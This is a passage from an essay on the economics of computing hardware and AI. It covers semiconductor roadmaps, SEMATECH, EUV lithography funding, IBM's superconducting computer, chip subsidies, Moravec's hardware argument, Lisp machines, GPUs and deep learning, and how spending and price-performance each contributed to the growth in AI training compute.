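Moore himself called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" (quoted in Schaller, 1996, *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"*). He was referring to the roadmap published by the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, and said everyone in the industry knew they would fall behind if they didn't stay close to its curve. The association published its first national roadmap in the early 1990s, and an international version followed at the end of the decade. The roadmaps set out what each generation of chips would require for up to 15 years ahead and marked the problems that nobody yet knew how to solve. According to Lécuyer, Moore and his associates established them to set the direction and pace of innovation.

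Beliefs about Moore's law often followed chip progress rather than determining its pace. The number of components on a chip was already doubling every year before Moore published his prediction. He lowered the rate in 1975 because he thought designers were running out of clever ways to save space. Mollick found that the density of memory chips had doubled only about every 26 months since the late 1970s, despite widespread belief in an 18-month rule.

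Companies also moved both faster and slower than the roadmaps. In the late 1990s the official schedule had a new generation every three years, but leading manufacturers moved to one every two years, probably to get ahead of each other. The 2001 roadmap projected that processors would run at more than 11 gigahertz (11 billion cycles a second) by 2010. Within a few years chips were getting too hot for speeds to keep rising as planned. Most processors in 2010 still ran at less than 4 gigahertz, although every major chip maker had known about the target and would have made money by reaching it.

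The roadmaps probably prevented delays by helping suppliers prepare for the same generation at the same time. But they didn't supply the research money, which had to grow enormously to keep Moore's law going. They could also discourage alternatives. IEEE Spectrum describes chip executives as largely locked into Moore's law because they believed their competitors and partners were. The last international roadmap in this form appeared in 2016, when only four companies were still building the most advanced factories, so there were fewer plans to coordinate.

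### SEMATECH and its members' research spending

Japan's success in memory chips led 14 American chip makers to form SEMATECH, a research consortium for improving manufacturing, in 1987. The companies together contributed about $100 million a year, and the US government matched it. In the early 1990s American companies regained the largest share of world chip sales, and SEMATECH's supporters gave it some of the credit. But Intel's processor sales were also booming, and South Korean companies were taking memory sales from Japan, so the timing is weak evidence that SEMATECH contributed to the recovery.

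In *High-Tech R&D Subsidies* (1996), Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared how research spending changed at SEMATECH's members and at other American chip makers. The members' total spending should have risen if the consortium mainly made them pay for research that benefited the whole industry, and fallen if it mainly let them share research that each would otherwise have done alone. Irwin and Klenow estimated that it fell by about $300 million a year. That is more than the consortium's entire budget, so total research spending probably fell even with the government's contribution.

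Companies that share research can spend less without slowing progress, because they no longer pay separately for the same advance. Irwin and Klenow thought that sharing best explained the lower spending they found. That explanation also weakens the case for the subsidy, because companies that save money by sharing research have a good reason to fund the consortium themselves, as SEMATECH's members did after federal funding ended in 1996. They might still have needed public money or government pressure to start cooperating.

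Irwin and Klenow's comparison has two weaknesses. SEMATECH's members included most of the largest American chip makers, so their research might have changed differently from that of smaller companies even without SEMATECH. SEMATECH also spent much of its money helping equipment suppliers. If a supplier used that help to build a better machine, non-members could buy it too, and the benefit would not appear in the comparison.

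### How rivals paid for extreme-ultraviolet lithography

Chip makers also jointly funded extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, a technology that one supplier would sell to all of them. EUV machines print circuits using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres in the previous generation, so they can print much finer patterns. Much of the early research took place at American national laboratories. When government funding ran short, Intel, AMD, Motorola and later others agreed to fund the work, at a cost of about $250 million from 1997. The Dutch company ASML joined the effort in 1999. American officials didn't want to share the technology with the Japanese manufacturers Nikon and Canon, both of which later gave up on EUV.

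In 2012, when ASML's machines were still not ready for mass production, Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to buy 23% of the company for about €3.9 billion. They also promised €1.38 billion for its research over five years. ASML returned the €3.9 billion to its other shareholders, so only the €1.38 billion was new research money. Two thirds of Intel's research contribution was for machines that could handle larger wafers, a project that the industry soon shelved.

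Intel, Samsung and TSMC competed in manufacturing, but none of them wanted to build lithography machines. Each would have benefited if the others had paid for the research, and committing money together gave each less reason to wait. Intel supplied 60% of the promised research money, but this did not give it an exclusive lead. Samsung and TSMC began using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography in commercial production in 2019, about four years before Intel.

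ASML would probably have continued developing EUV without the 2012 agreement, since it had already spent years on the technology and delivered early machines to customers. The extra money reduced its risk and may have saved some time, although EUV still arrived more than a decade later than the industry had first hoped. Chip makers could also use older machines to print each fine pattern in several passes. TSMC introduced its first 7-nanometre process in 2018 without EUV. Extra passes raise costs and the risk of defects, so without EUV the next generations of chips would probably have been more expensive or arrived later.

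ASML finished developing EUV after its rivals had dropped out, and it is still the only company that sells EUV machines. Competition among suppliers therefore wasn't necessary to complete the technology, but competition among ASML's customers gave them a strong reason to pay for it.

### IBM's superconducting computer

In the 1960s IBM began trying to build a computer from Josephson junctions, tiny switches made of two superconductors with a very thin insulator between them. The switches were extremely fast and used little power, but they had to stay close to absolute zero, because superconductors lose all electrical resistance only when they are cold enough. According to *Between research and development* (Mody, 2016), the National Security Agency agreed in 1972 to pay about a quarter of the cost because it hoped for a computer fast enough to break Soviet codes. At its peak in the early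 1980s, the programme employed about 125 people and cost $20 million a year.

IBM's project to build a superconducting computer looked reasonable because many engineers expected heat to become a serious problem for silicon. *Cold numbers* (De Liso, Filatrella and colleagues, 2019) describes a 1980 IBM estimate that a silicon computer running 250 million instructions a second would give off about 20 kilowatts of heat, while a superconducting one would give off less than 10 watts. IBM's researchers also expected their computer to be at least ten times as fast as silicon machines.

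A less optimistic internal study in 1980 estimated that a superconducting chip might one day be three to six times as fast as a silicon chip that used the same power. If silicon chips doubled in speed every three years, they would make up that difference in about five to eight years. Twelve of the 15 members of an IBM task force voted to cancel the programme, but the company gave it two more years under a new manager, Joseph Logue. By 1983 the advantage looked even smaller. Some circuits occasionally failed to reset, and fixing this would make the chips slower. The memory was also proving hard to shrink. IBM ended the programme that September. Mody estimates that the company had spent roughly a quarter of a billion of today's dollars on it.

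Logue later wrote that his 125 people could not compete with the thousands around the world who were improving silicon. Companies sold silicon chips for calculators, telephones, computers and weapons and used the revenue to fund further improvements, so the work didn't depend on one research budget. IBM and the NSA could afford a large laboratory, but not an effort on that scale.

Bad management at IBM is unlikely to be the main reason for the failure, because a Japanese programme had a similar result. Japan's industry ministry started its own eight-year project with Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC in 1981, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Will the NSA Finally Build Its Superconducting Spy Computer?*. De Liso and colleagues report that the ministry's laboratory put in nearly $135 million and that the project produced a working processor. But silicon had improved too quickly for the project to catch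 up.

Without the NSA's money, IBM would probably have run a smaller version of the programme, since it had started the research itself and paid for three quarters of it. Silicon chips would have improved at much the same rate. But Mody writes that some of the programme's staff later helped IBM move its computers to a different kind of silicon transistor, which helped save the company from bankruptcy in the early 1990s.

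ASML had an easier task with EUV than IBM had with its superconducting computer. EUV improved the silicon chips that customers already bought, so ASML could use the industry's existing designs, factories and revenue. IBM had to replace most of these and outperform silicon chips that were still improving.

### Soviet computing

The Soviet government also paid for research on superconducting electronics, which produced excellent laboratory work. In 1986, according to De Liso and colleagues, Soviet scientists built what was then the world's fastest circuit, which ran at up to 30 gigahertz.

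The computers that Soviet organisations actually used were much further behind. In the late 1960s the government decided to copy IBM's System/360 instead of continuing to develop its own large computers. The first copies appeared in the early 1970s, about eight years after IBM announced the original. Soviet engineers finished their copy of Intel's 8086 processor around 1985, seven years after Intel released it. Copying made it easier to use Western software, but work on a copy could start only after the original was on sale.

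The lack of rival sellers was probably one reason for this delay. Ministries set production targets for Soviet factories, and the factories' customers usually couldn't buy elsewhere. A manager who stopped production to install a better process risked missing the target and gained little if the new chips were cheaper. Research institutes did compete, but for officials' support rather than computer users' money.

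It is hard to say how much of the Soviet lag was due to the lack of competition, because Western governments also restricted exports of chip-making equipment, Soviet factories struggled to get pure enough materials, and civilian demand for computers was small. In the American missile programmes, by contrast, the government paid but several private companies competed for its orders. Taiwan's government likewise supplied nearly half of TSMC's starting capital in 1987, but the company then had to win customers abroad. State money seems to have worked better where the companies receiving it could lose business to competitors.

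### American and Chinese subsidies

Governments are now spending far more on chips than they did in any of these earlier programmes. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues studied government support for the industry in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (2024), using historical evidence, a computer analysis of policy documents and an economic model of chip production. They concluded that this support had been vital to the industry's growth in many countries, and that China's subsidies were large but not unusual for the size of its market.

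Goldberg and colleagues also used their model to estimate how much manufacturers learn from producing more chips, a common argument for subsidies. They found that learning by doing was real but smaller than people usually assume, and that much of the knowledge spread to other countries. A subsidy for a factory in one country can therefore lower costs elsewhere, for instance when a chip designer takes what it learned at one foundry to another. They warned that this depends on companies choosing to share knowledge, which companies can also withhold from some countries. They described these estimates as preliminary. If the estimates are right, paying a company to make more of today's chips is a fairly weak way to make computing cheaper.

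China's national chip fund raised 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, about $95 billion altogether. Among the companies it backed, YMTC became a serious competitor in flash memory, and SMIC made the 7-nanometre processor in a phone Huawei sold in 2023, five years after TSMC started making chips of that generation. There were also expensive failures, such as Wuhan Hongxin, a chip company backed by local government that collapsed without producing chips commercially.

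*Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) found that Chinese subsidies to listed companies in many industries tended to go to less productive companies and did not make them more productive afterwards. Chips could be an exception, and the government may care more about independence from foreign suppliers than about productivity. American export controls make the effect of chip subsidies even harder to judge. The controls held SMIC back by keeping EUV machines out of China, but they also gave Chinese customers a reason to buy from domestic companies they might otherwise have ignored.

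The American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for manufacturing, about $11 billion for research, and a tax credit that initially covered 25% of investment in chip factories. Its clearest result is TSMC's plant in Arizona, which began large-scale production of 4-nanometre chips in late 2024. TSMC had announced the plant in 2020, two years before the Act, although it was already counting on public support. It would probably have built something in Arizona without the Act, but perhaps not the larger site it later planned. Results have been slower elsewhere. In 2025 Intel postponed the opening of its first Ohio factory to 2030 or later, and the government converted most of its remaining support for Intel into a stake of about 10% in the company.

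The Arizona plant has made the chip supply less dependent on Taiwan, which was one of the Act's main purposes. It hasn't made computing cheaper. TSMC was already using the same process in Taiwan, and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in 2025 that chips from Arizona would cost between 5% and 20% more. More factories could still lower prices during a shortage if TSMC would not have built the same capacity elsewhere.

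The Act's research money had a better chance of speeding up long-run progress, because it could pay for new processes and materials instead of another factory using existing ones. Much of it was meant for Natcast, a non-profit created to run a national chip research centre. In August 2025 the Commerce Department took back up to $7.4 billion that the previous administration had promised Natcast.

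## Hardware built for AI and hardware AI borrowed from other markets

For most of its history, AI research has run on computers that companies developed for other customers. Moravec argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that AI programs improve about as fast as researchers get access to faster machines. If he was right, AI progress depended for decades on what other buyers would pay for.

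### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, measured computing power in MIPS (millions of instructions per second) and drew much of his evidence from computer vision. A program could follow a white line on a mottled background with 1 MIPS, track a complicated grey pattern with 10, and follow a road with 100. More power also changed how programs read printed text. On 10-MIPS computers, they relied on features that programmers had worked out by hand, while with over 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

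He estimates that computers in general became 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, while a typical AI program had about 1 MIPS throughout. In the 1950s, the few AI centres had used some of the largest computers in the world. Early results disappointed funders, who then paid for cheaper machines, and later budgets had to cover many more research groups.

| Period | Typical computer in AI research | Cost | Speed |
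|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s | IBM 704 | Similar to a 1998 supercomputer (tens of millions of dollars) | Under 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | A few million dollars | Under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | Vax | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | About 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Basic personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

In AI, spending per computer fell about as fast as price-performance rose, so researchers got more and cheaper machines instead of faster ones.

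By 1990 even a basic PC supplied 1 MIPS, and researchers had no reason to buy anything cheaper. Their computers then improved along with everyone else's, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998, slightly faster than doubling every year. Moravec partly credited competition, noting that the industry had become more competitive in the 1980s and that the time needed to bring out a new generation of computers had fallen from two years to less than nine months. AI researchers benefited from this competition even though they were a tiny part of the market.

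Chess was the most visible exception to the 30-year freeze. A winning program was good publicity, so computer makers lent their best machines. Some supercomputers played in tournaments as a test before their makers shipped them to nuclear weapons laboratories. IBM later built special chips for Deep Blue, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary program needs about 16,000 instructions to examine each position, so Moravec rated Deep Blue at about 3 million MIPS for chess alone, thousands of times the computing power most AI researchers had.

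### A hundredfold more computing for a few researchers

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked Moravec whose computer mattered for progress in AI. If it was the typical researcher's, Hanson pointed out, funders could speed up progress by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing the rest. If it was the best machine that anyone in AI had, Moravec needed to show how powerful that machine was between 1960 and 1990.

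Moravec replied that AI had never had enough money for a supercomputer. Taking the equipment from 99% of AI sites and giving it to the other 1% would have made each remaining site 100 times as powerful, which he called about a seven-year advantage. The figure follows from the number of doublings in a factor of 100:

log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 doublings, or 6.6 years at one doubling a year

The same concentration gives a longer lead when hardware improves slowly. If computers double in power only every two years, as Moravec thought they had for decades after the war, everyone else needs about 13 years to catch up.

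He added that the political reaction would probably have cut funding by 90%. Hanson answered that the surviving 1% would still have been better off, with ten times their original computing power. That was a lead of about 3.3 years, so by Moravec's reasoning the plan was still good.

Moravec then worked through a simple model in which a thousand researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer that costs $100,000 a year. He assumed that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS and that the cost of computing halves every year. He considered what would happen if funders kept the computing budget the same but divided it among fewer people.

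| Researchers | Computing power for each, compared with the first case | Year in which the hardware is powerful enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 |
| 125 | 8 | 17 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 |

Spending the saved salaries on computers would bring these dates forward by up to another year. But Moravec didn't believe that ten researchers could finish in 14 years. He thought progress depended on trial and error and partly on luck, so fewer people would make fewer discoveries. In year 14, each AI would also cost $10 million a year to run, and few uses would be worth that much.

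Hanson said the model still needed a production function, a rule giving the rate of successful experiments for any combination of people and computers. He noted that if extra researchers were always equally useful, the best plan would be to stop all research now and hire millions of people as soon as the hardware became cheap enough.

Without such a rule, a hundredfold concentration of computing gives a seven-year lead in hardware but an unknown lead in AI. Hanson also suspected that Moravec's examples were unrepresentative. Many researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because they knew these needed so much computing, and had chosen problems where they thought programs mainly lacked knowledge. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computers, but he thought computing power was what limited AI at the time.

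His forecast that suitable hardware would arrive in the 2020s assumed that AI would keep using cheap, mass-market machines. He thought nobody would devote a $20 million supercomputer to imitating one person. He suggested to Hanson that Microsoft or another company might give its researchers much more computing power, but he expected this to speed up the work only somewhat. AI developers now spend billions of dollars on hardware, so the consumer market no longer limits them in the way he described.

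### Computers designed for AI in the 1980s

AI researchers had already tried building their own computers instead of relying on ordinary ones. Moravec recalled that robotics groups usually needed about five years to get a special vision computer working well, and by then a general-purpose machine could do the same job for less. In 1992 he tried to run a robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. The processors exchanged data slowly, so he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of the machine, compared with 20 MIPS for the ordinary workstation on his desk.

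The best-known computers designed for AI were Lisp machines, which had circuits that helped run programs in Lisp, the main language of American AI research. Lisp machines were very good for writing complicated software, and they gave each researcher a whole computer at a time when 15 people at MIT's AI laboratory were sharing one. Manufacturers had made perhaps 7,000 Lisp machines by 1988.

Much of the demand came from the US government. In 1983 DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, began Strategic Computing, a ten-year programme costing about $1 billion to develop machine intelligence. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*, the programme paid for new computer designs, chips made of gallium arsenide instead of silicon, and military uses such as robotic vehicles. It also bought Lisp machines for researchers. According to the Good Science Project,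 DARPA first bought 30 from a company called Symbolics in March 1984, for $2.8 million, and had spent more than $8 million on Lisp machines by the end of 1985. It negotiated discounts of 35% to 45%.

By 1986 most of the researchers wanted general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun instead of Lisp machines. The workstations ran Lisp well enough, did many other things and cost a third or a quarter as much. Most of the Lisp machines DARPA bought were obsolete within a couple of years.

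In *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI*, Symbolics co-founder Dan Weinreb gave several reasons for the company's failure. Programmers found ways to make Lisp run well on ordinary processors, and customers wanted software that ran only on ordinary workstations. Workstation makers could also use the faster and cheaper processors that Intel, Motorola and IBM kept releasing, while Symbolics designed its own.

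Companies with more buyers had a large advantage. If a new processor costs $30 million to develop, a company that sells 7,000 computers has to recover about $4,300 on each one, while a company that sells 7 million has to recover about $4. The larger company can also afford to develop the next processor sooner.

Weinreb also blamed bad management, long leases on offices Symbolics didn't need, and a collapse of interest in AI around 1988. These problems hurt the company, but they can't explain why researchers had already switched to workstations by 1986, when someone else was paying for their computers.

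Japan's Fifth Generation project had a similar outcome. The industry ministry started it in 1982 and spent about 54 billion yen over ten years on computers that would draw logical conclusions at high speed. Its engineers built working machines with hundreds of processors running in parallel. But the machines needed their own programming language, few companies had a use for them, and workstations got fast enough to run most logic programs. The project had also committed to logic-based AI, and later researchers had more success with programs that learn from data.

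Despite these failures, some government funding was useful. Andreas Bechtolsheim designed the first Sun workstation during DARPA-funded research at Stanford University. DARPA also paid for MOSIS, a service that let researchers share the cost of manufacturing experimental chips. The Good Science Project considers MOSIS much more successful than the purchases of Lisp machines, partly because MOSIS bought time in other companies' factories instead of owning equipment that would become obsolete.

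Strategic Computing's overall achievements are harder to judge. Roland and Shiman (2002) report in *Strategic Computing* that even the program's veterans disagreed about its goals and achievements. In *ARPA and SCI*, Gwern calls the results mixed and suggests that many of the goals may have been impossible at the time. That would fit Moravec's view, since even the best workstations of the 1980s were far too slow for the methods that worked later.

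### How video games paid for deep learning

The hardware that finally gave AI researchers much more computing power was built for computer games. A game has to calculate the colour of a million or more pixels many times a second, and the calculation is much the same for each pixel. Graphics processing units (GPUs) do thousands of these calculations at once. A neural network, a program that learns by adjusting millions of numbers, also needs a huge number of similar calculations that can be done at the same time.

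*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) compares an Intel server processor with an Nvidia GPU from 2016. The GPU ran at about a third of the clock speed but could do 3,584 calculations at a time, against 28 for the Intel chip, and its memory delivered data almost ten times as fast.

GPUs were already in almost every computer, but few people could program them for anything except graphics. The Cell processor, which IBM, Sony and Toshiba developed and Sony used in the PlayStation 3, was discontinued partly because it was also hard to program. Nvidia released CUDA, software that made its GPUs much easier to use for other work, and added circuits to its gaming chips to support it. Gamers paid for most of the hardware, but Nvidia had also deliberately invested in a market that hardly existed yet, made up mostly of scientists and engineers.

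In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won ImageNet, a contest in which programs identify what is in a photograph. It got 16.4% of the images wrong, compared with 25.8% for the previous year's winner. Its three developers at the University of Toronto had trained it in less than a week on two graphics cards (GPUs) made for gaming, which had sold for about $500 each. Every later winner that Thompson and Spanuth knew of also ran on GPUs and used deep learning, which relies on neural networks with many layers.

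Thompson and Spanuth think deep learning would have remained stagnant without faster hardware. AlexNet also benefited from training on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, which earlier researchers didn't have, so Hanson was right that computing power wasn't the only limit. But researchers had known how to build neural networks for decades, and most had lost interest in the 1990s, partly because computers were too slow to train large ones.

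Before 2012, probably no one would have paid to develop a similar chip just for neural networks. A new chip cost tens of millions of dollars to develop, only a small group of researchers would have wanted it, and they couldn't have promised that it would work. Thompson and Spanuth found that even companies with a lot of computing experience struggle to predict what they would gain from new hardware, and usually find out by trying chips that already exist. AI researchers could test an unfashionable idea cheaply because gamers had paid for graphics chips, whereas the builders of Lisp machines and Fifth Generation computers had to choose a method before building the hardware.

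### When AI began to shape the chips

AI developers started to order their own designs once they knew what they needed. In 2013 Google estimated that if people used its voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double the capacity of its data centres. It then designed the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip that did little except run neural networks. According to Thompson and Spanuth, this took 15 months and probably cost tens of millions of dollars. Google said the improvement equalled seven years of Moore's law. With a doubling every two years, that is about an elevenfold gain.

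The TPU succeeded where Lisp machines had failed partly because ordinary processors were improving more slowly by then and took longer to catch up. Google also had enough work to keep a large number of TPUs busy, and didn't need to sell them to outside customers. Although the chip was specialised, a foundry made it with a process that many other companies used. Smartphones were the largest source of revenue for TSMC, the biggest foundry, until 2022. Google therefore targeted its investment at the chip's design and relied on factories that phone buyers had largely paid for.

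Nvidia added the 16-bit hardware and Tensor Cores that suit AI in 2016 and 2017, when AI still brought in little of its revenue. In the year to January 2017, Nvidia sold about $4.1 billion of gaming products and $0.8 billion of data-centre products, and Thompson and Spanuth cite an estimate that deep learning accounted for about half of the data-centre sales. Nvidia was using profits from games to prepare for an AI market that it expected to grow.

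Google's TPU may also have pushed Nvidia to add Tensor Cores, but the timing is inconclusive. Google announced the TPU in May 2016, only a year before Nvidia announced its first chip with Tensor Cores, and such chips usually take several years to design.

By 2018 Nvidia was also putting AI hardware into its gaming cards, where it used Tensor Cores to sharpen images. The year to January 2023 was the first in which its data-centre sales exceeded its gaming sales, so buyers of AI chips began to supply most of the money for new designs about a decade after AlexNet.

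### Why specialised chips might slow everyone else down

Thompson and Spanuth worry that this change will harm people who can't use specialised chips. For decades almost everyone bought similar general-purpose processors. Sales paid for better processors, which attracted more buyers, who paid for the next improvement. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg had described this cycle and called such products general purpose technologies. Thompson and Spanuth argue that if AI developers and other large users switch to specialised chips, general-purpose processors will have fewer buyers to fund them and will improve more slowly, which will give still more users a reason to switch.

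Their model compares one specialised chip with a series of general-purpose chips that costs the same. Let T be the number of years that the series lasts and r the yearly growth rate of general-purpose performance, in logarithmic form. The specialised chip is worth buying if it is initially faster by at least this factor:

break-even speed-up = (eʳᵀ − 1) / (rT)

The right-hand side is the average speed of the general-purpose chips over the whole period, relative to their starting speed. Thompson and Spanuth assume that a general-purpose chip costs about $100 and that people replace it every four years. A specialised chip costs $50 to make, plus a share of $30 million in development costs. If its designer makes 167,000 chips, that share is $180, so each chip costs $230. The same money would buy about nine years' worth of general-purpose chips. If those chips improve by 48% a year, their average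 speed over that time is about ten times their starting speed, so the specialised chip has to be ten times as fast.

When general-purpose chips improve by only 8% a year, a specialized chip that is ten times as fast is worthwhile with as few as 27,000 units. For a specialized chip that is twice as fast, this slower improvement lowers the break-even number from about 1 million to 81,000.

These numbers probably exaggerate the change. The 8% comes from the official US price index for 2008 to 2013, which Byrne, Oliner and Sichel found had missed much of the improvement in microprocessors. Thompson and Spanuth also report another measure, in which processor performance grew by 22% a year after 2005. The model also becomes unrealistic for small orders. In an order of 27,000 specialised chips, each costs as much as 46 years' worth of general-purpose ones, which is longer than anyone would use a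 chip.

The reasoning behind the model is stronger than its exact results. A general-purpose chip that improves by 48% a year catches up with a specialised chip that is ten times better in about six years. At 22% a year it takes almost 12 years, and at 8% about 30. Slower improvement in general-purpose chips therefore makes specialised chips more attractive, even if the slowdown was smaller than the official index suggested.

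Thompson and Spanuth expected some users to miss out on the benefits of specialised chips. Databases are hard to speed up with such chips because their work arrives unpredictably and some of it can't safely be done at the same time, such as two withdrawals from one bank account. Climate scientists could use a specialised chip but are too few to pay for one. Small companies might together have enough demand but can't easily organise a joint order. Cloud companies can help by buying specialised chips and renting them out.

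### How the prediction has turned out

Large technology companies have moved to specialised chips much as Thompson and Spanuth expected, and several now order custom AI chips in large numbers. The users left behind have also done worse. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit price-performance on Nvidia chips grew several times as fast as 64-bit, as one would expect if climate scientists had to rely on chips designed for other users.

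Ordinary server processors have also improved, but more slowly per dollar. AMD's largest had 32 cores in 2017 and 192 in 2024, while its launch price rose from about $4,200 to $14,800. Cores per dollar rose only about 70% in those seven years, before adjusting for inflation, although each core also got faster.

Some users have adapted by changing their methods. Thompson and Spanuth predicted that programmers would rewrite their software to suit the new chips, and weather forecasters have done so. In 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began using a neural network for some of its daily forecasts alongside its traditional physical model. Changing methods doesn't help users whose problems need exact 64-bit calculation.

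The predictions about manufacturing have been less accurate. Many of the experts Thompson and Spanuth interviewed doubted that it would be worth shrinking transistors beyond the 7-nanometre generation. But TSMC was mass-producing 5-nanometre chips by 2020 and 3-nanometre chips by the end of 2022. In the 2021 version of *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, Thompson and Spanuth calculated that if costs and sales kept growing at their recent rates, the industry could support only one leading manufacturer by some point between 2026 and 2032. They meant this as a warning that the trends couldn't continue, and expected manufacturers to respond by introducing new generations much less often. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all still make advanced chips, though the US government now owns part of Intel.

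Thompson and Spanuth put the semiconductor industry's revenue at $343 billion in 2016, after two decades of growth at about 5% a year. Revenue then grew faster, at nearly 8% a year, to more than $600 billion in 2024, and AI accelerators supplied much of the recent increase. Thompson and Spanuth had expected many specialised chips to be made in older, cheaper factories. AI developers wanted advanced factories instead, so their money now helps pay for manufacturing processes that AMD and Apple also use for general-purpose processors.

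The market for chip designs has therefore split much more than the market for manufacturing. It is also unclear how much the split has slowed progress in ordinary processors. Their speed growth had already stalled around 2005, when chips began to overheat, years before deep learning attracted many buyers. So far, specialised chips seem to be more a response to that slowdown than its cause.

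## How much of AI's computing growth is spending, and what forecasts assume

The computing power used to train AI models has grown much faster than the computing power a dollar buys, mostly because developers have spent more. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training them has grown about 3.5-fold a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 1.43, so a dollar spent on training bought roughly 43% more computing each year.

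### Growth in training compute

Growth rates multiply, so their logarithms show how much each one contributed:

share due to spending = ln(3.5) / ln(5) ≈ 78%

The other 22% came from cheaper computing. Some of the extra spending paid for longer training runs, the weeks or months during which chips adjust a model's numbers. Epoch AI estimates that these runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Using the same chips for twice as long costs about twice as much, so this increase is part of the 3.5-fold growth in cost. The rest, about 2.5-fold a year, is growth in the value of the hardware used at one time to train a model.

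| Source of growth | Yearly growth | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| More hardware working at once, by value | 2.5× | 57% |
| Longer training runs | 1.4× | 21% |
| More computing per dollar | 1.43× | 22% |
| Training compute | 5× | 100% |

The shares are approximate because Epoch AI estimated the rates separately, and not always from the same models.

Growth can also be broken down by counting chips instead of dollars. For models released since 2018, Epoch AI found that the number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, training time 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. By this method, chip speed accounts for about 27% of the growth. But the method counts a faster chip as pure technical progress even if the buyer paid more for it, so it is a weaker measure of price-performance. The three rates multiply to 3.6, less than the 4.2-fold yearly growth in training compute in the same data,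 because developers often disclose some of these figures and not others.

By both methods, better chips supplied a minority of the growth. Epoch AI also attributes most of the growth since 2010 to spending. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that developers used the money mainly to build larger machines, some with more than 100,000 chips.

Longer training runs probably can't contribute for many more years. A developer that wants to release a model on a certain date can start training early, or wait and start with better chips and methods. Let T be the length of the run in years and g the combined growth rate of hardware and algorithms. In a simple version of this trade-off, the useful computing that a developer gets from a given budget of hardware is proportional to:

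T × e^(−gT)

This is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that computing per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year and algorithms threefold, so g = ln(1.35) + ln(3) ≈ 1.4. The best length for a training run is then about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI expects training runs to reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, if the other sources of growth continued unchanged, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. Developers could make up the difference by buying or renting more chips to use at once.

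### Growth in total AI compute

Training a leading model uses only a small part of the world's AI chips. For AI chips as a whole, spending and price-performance have contributed more equally to the growth in computing power. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Price-performance has grown 49% a year, so spending must have grown about 68% a year (2.5 / 1.49 ≈ 1.68), which would account for about 57% of the growth in computing power. The 68% estimate fits company accounts well, since investment by the largest technology companies has been growing about 70% a year.

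The average hides a large change from one year to the next. Adding up the quarterly estimates from Epoch AI gives these yearly figures:

| Year | Spending on AI chips (2025 dollars) | Growth in spending | Growth in price-performance | Share of compute growth due to spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | | | |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1× | 1.23× | 85% |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.6× | 1.91× | 43% |

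Buyers got more computing in 2024 mostly by buying more chips, but in 2025 more of the increase came from switching to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Because a single year can give a misleading picture of what drives growth, it is safer to average over at least one full change of chip generation.

Growth in new computing capacity was about sixfold in 2023 and has slowed since. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown after 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They may also reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had not yet appeared in the sales figures.

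The result also depends on how the chips are used. Epoch AI built a separate index for AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks in many steps. This index accounts for memory and communication between chips. Capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year by that index, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Splitting only the raw figure between spending and price-performance therefore understates how much the hardware improved for agents.

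### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

A single developer's computing power can also grow faster than the world's if the developer takes a larger share of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the computing power available to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled each year. OpenAI's share grew by about a third each year, but it still used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most compute, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta, probably used less than half between them.

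AI companies can grow only so much by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% and their share kept growing by a third each year, they would have more than 80% after five years. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the world's supply.

AI has been taking a larger share of chip manufacturing too. Some forecasters therefore prefer to leave out dollars and start from the factories:

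training compute = speed per square millimetre of chip × area of chips produced × share used in one run × length of the run

Here too, the share can't grow forever. In online discussions, one forecaster put AI's share of TSMC's most advanced production at only 5% to 10%. If that guess is right, AI chip makers could expand for several years by outbidding phone and PC companies for space in existing factories. After that, they would have to wait for new ones. Unlike the dollar version, this formula isn't affected by changes in sellers' profit margins.

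### The debate over "AI and Compute"

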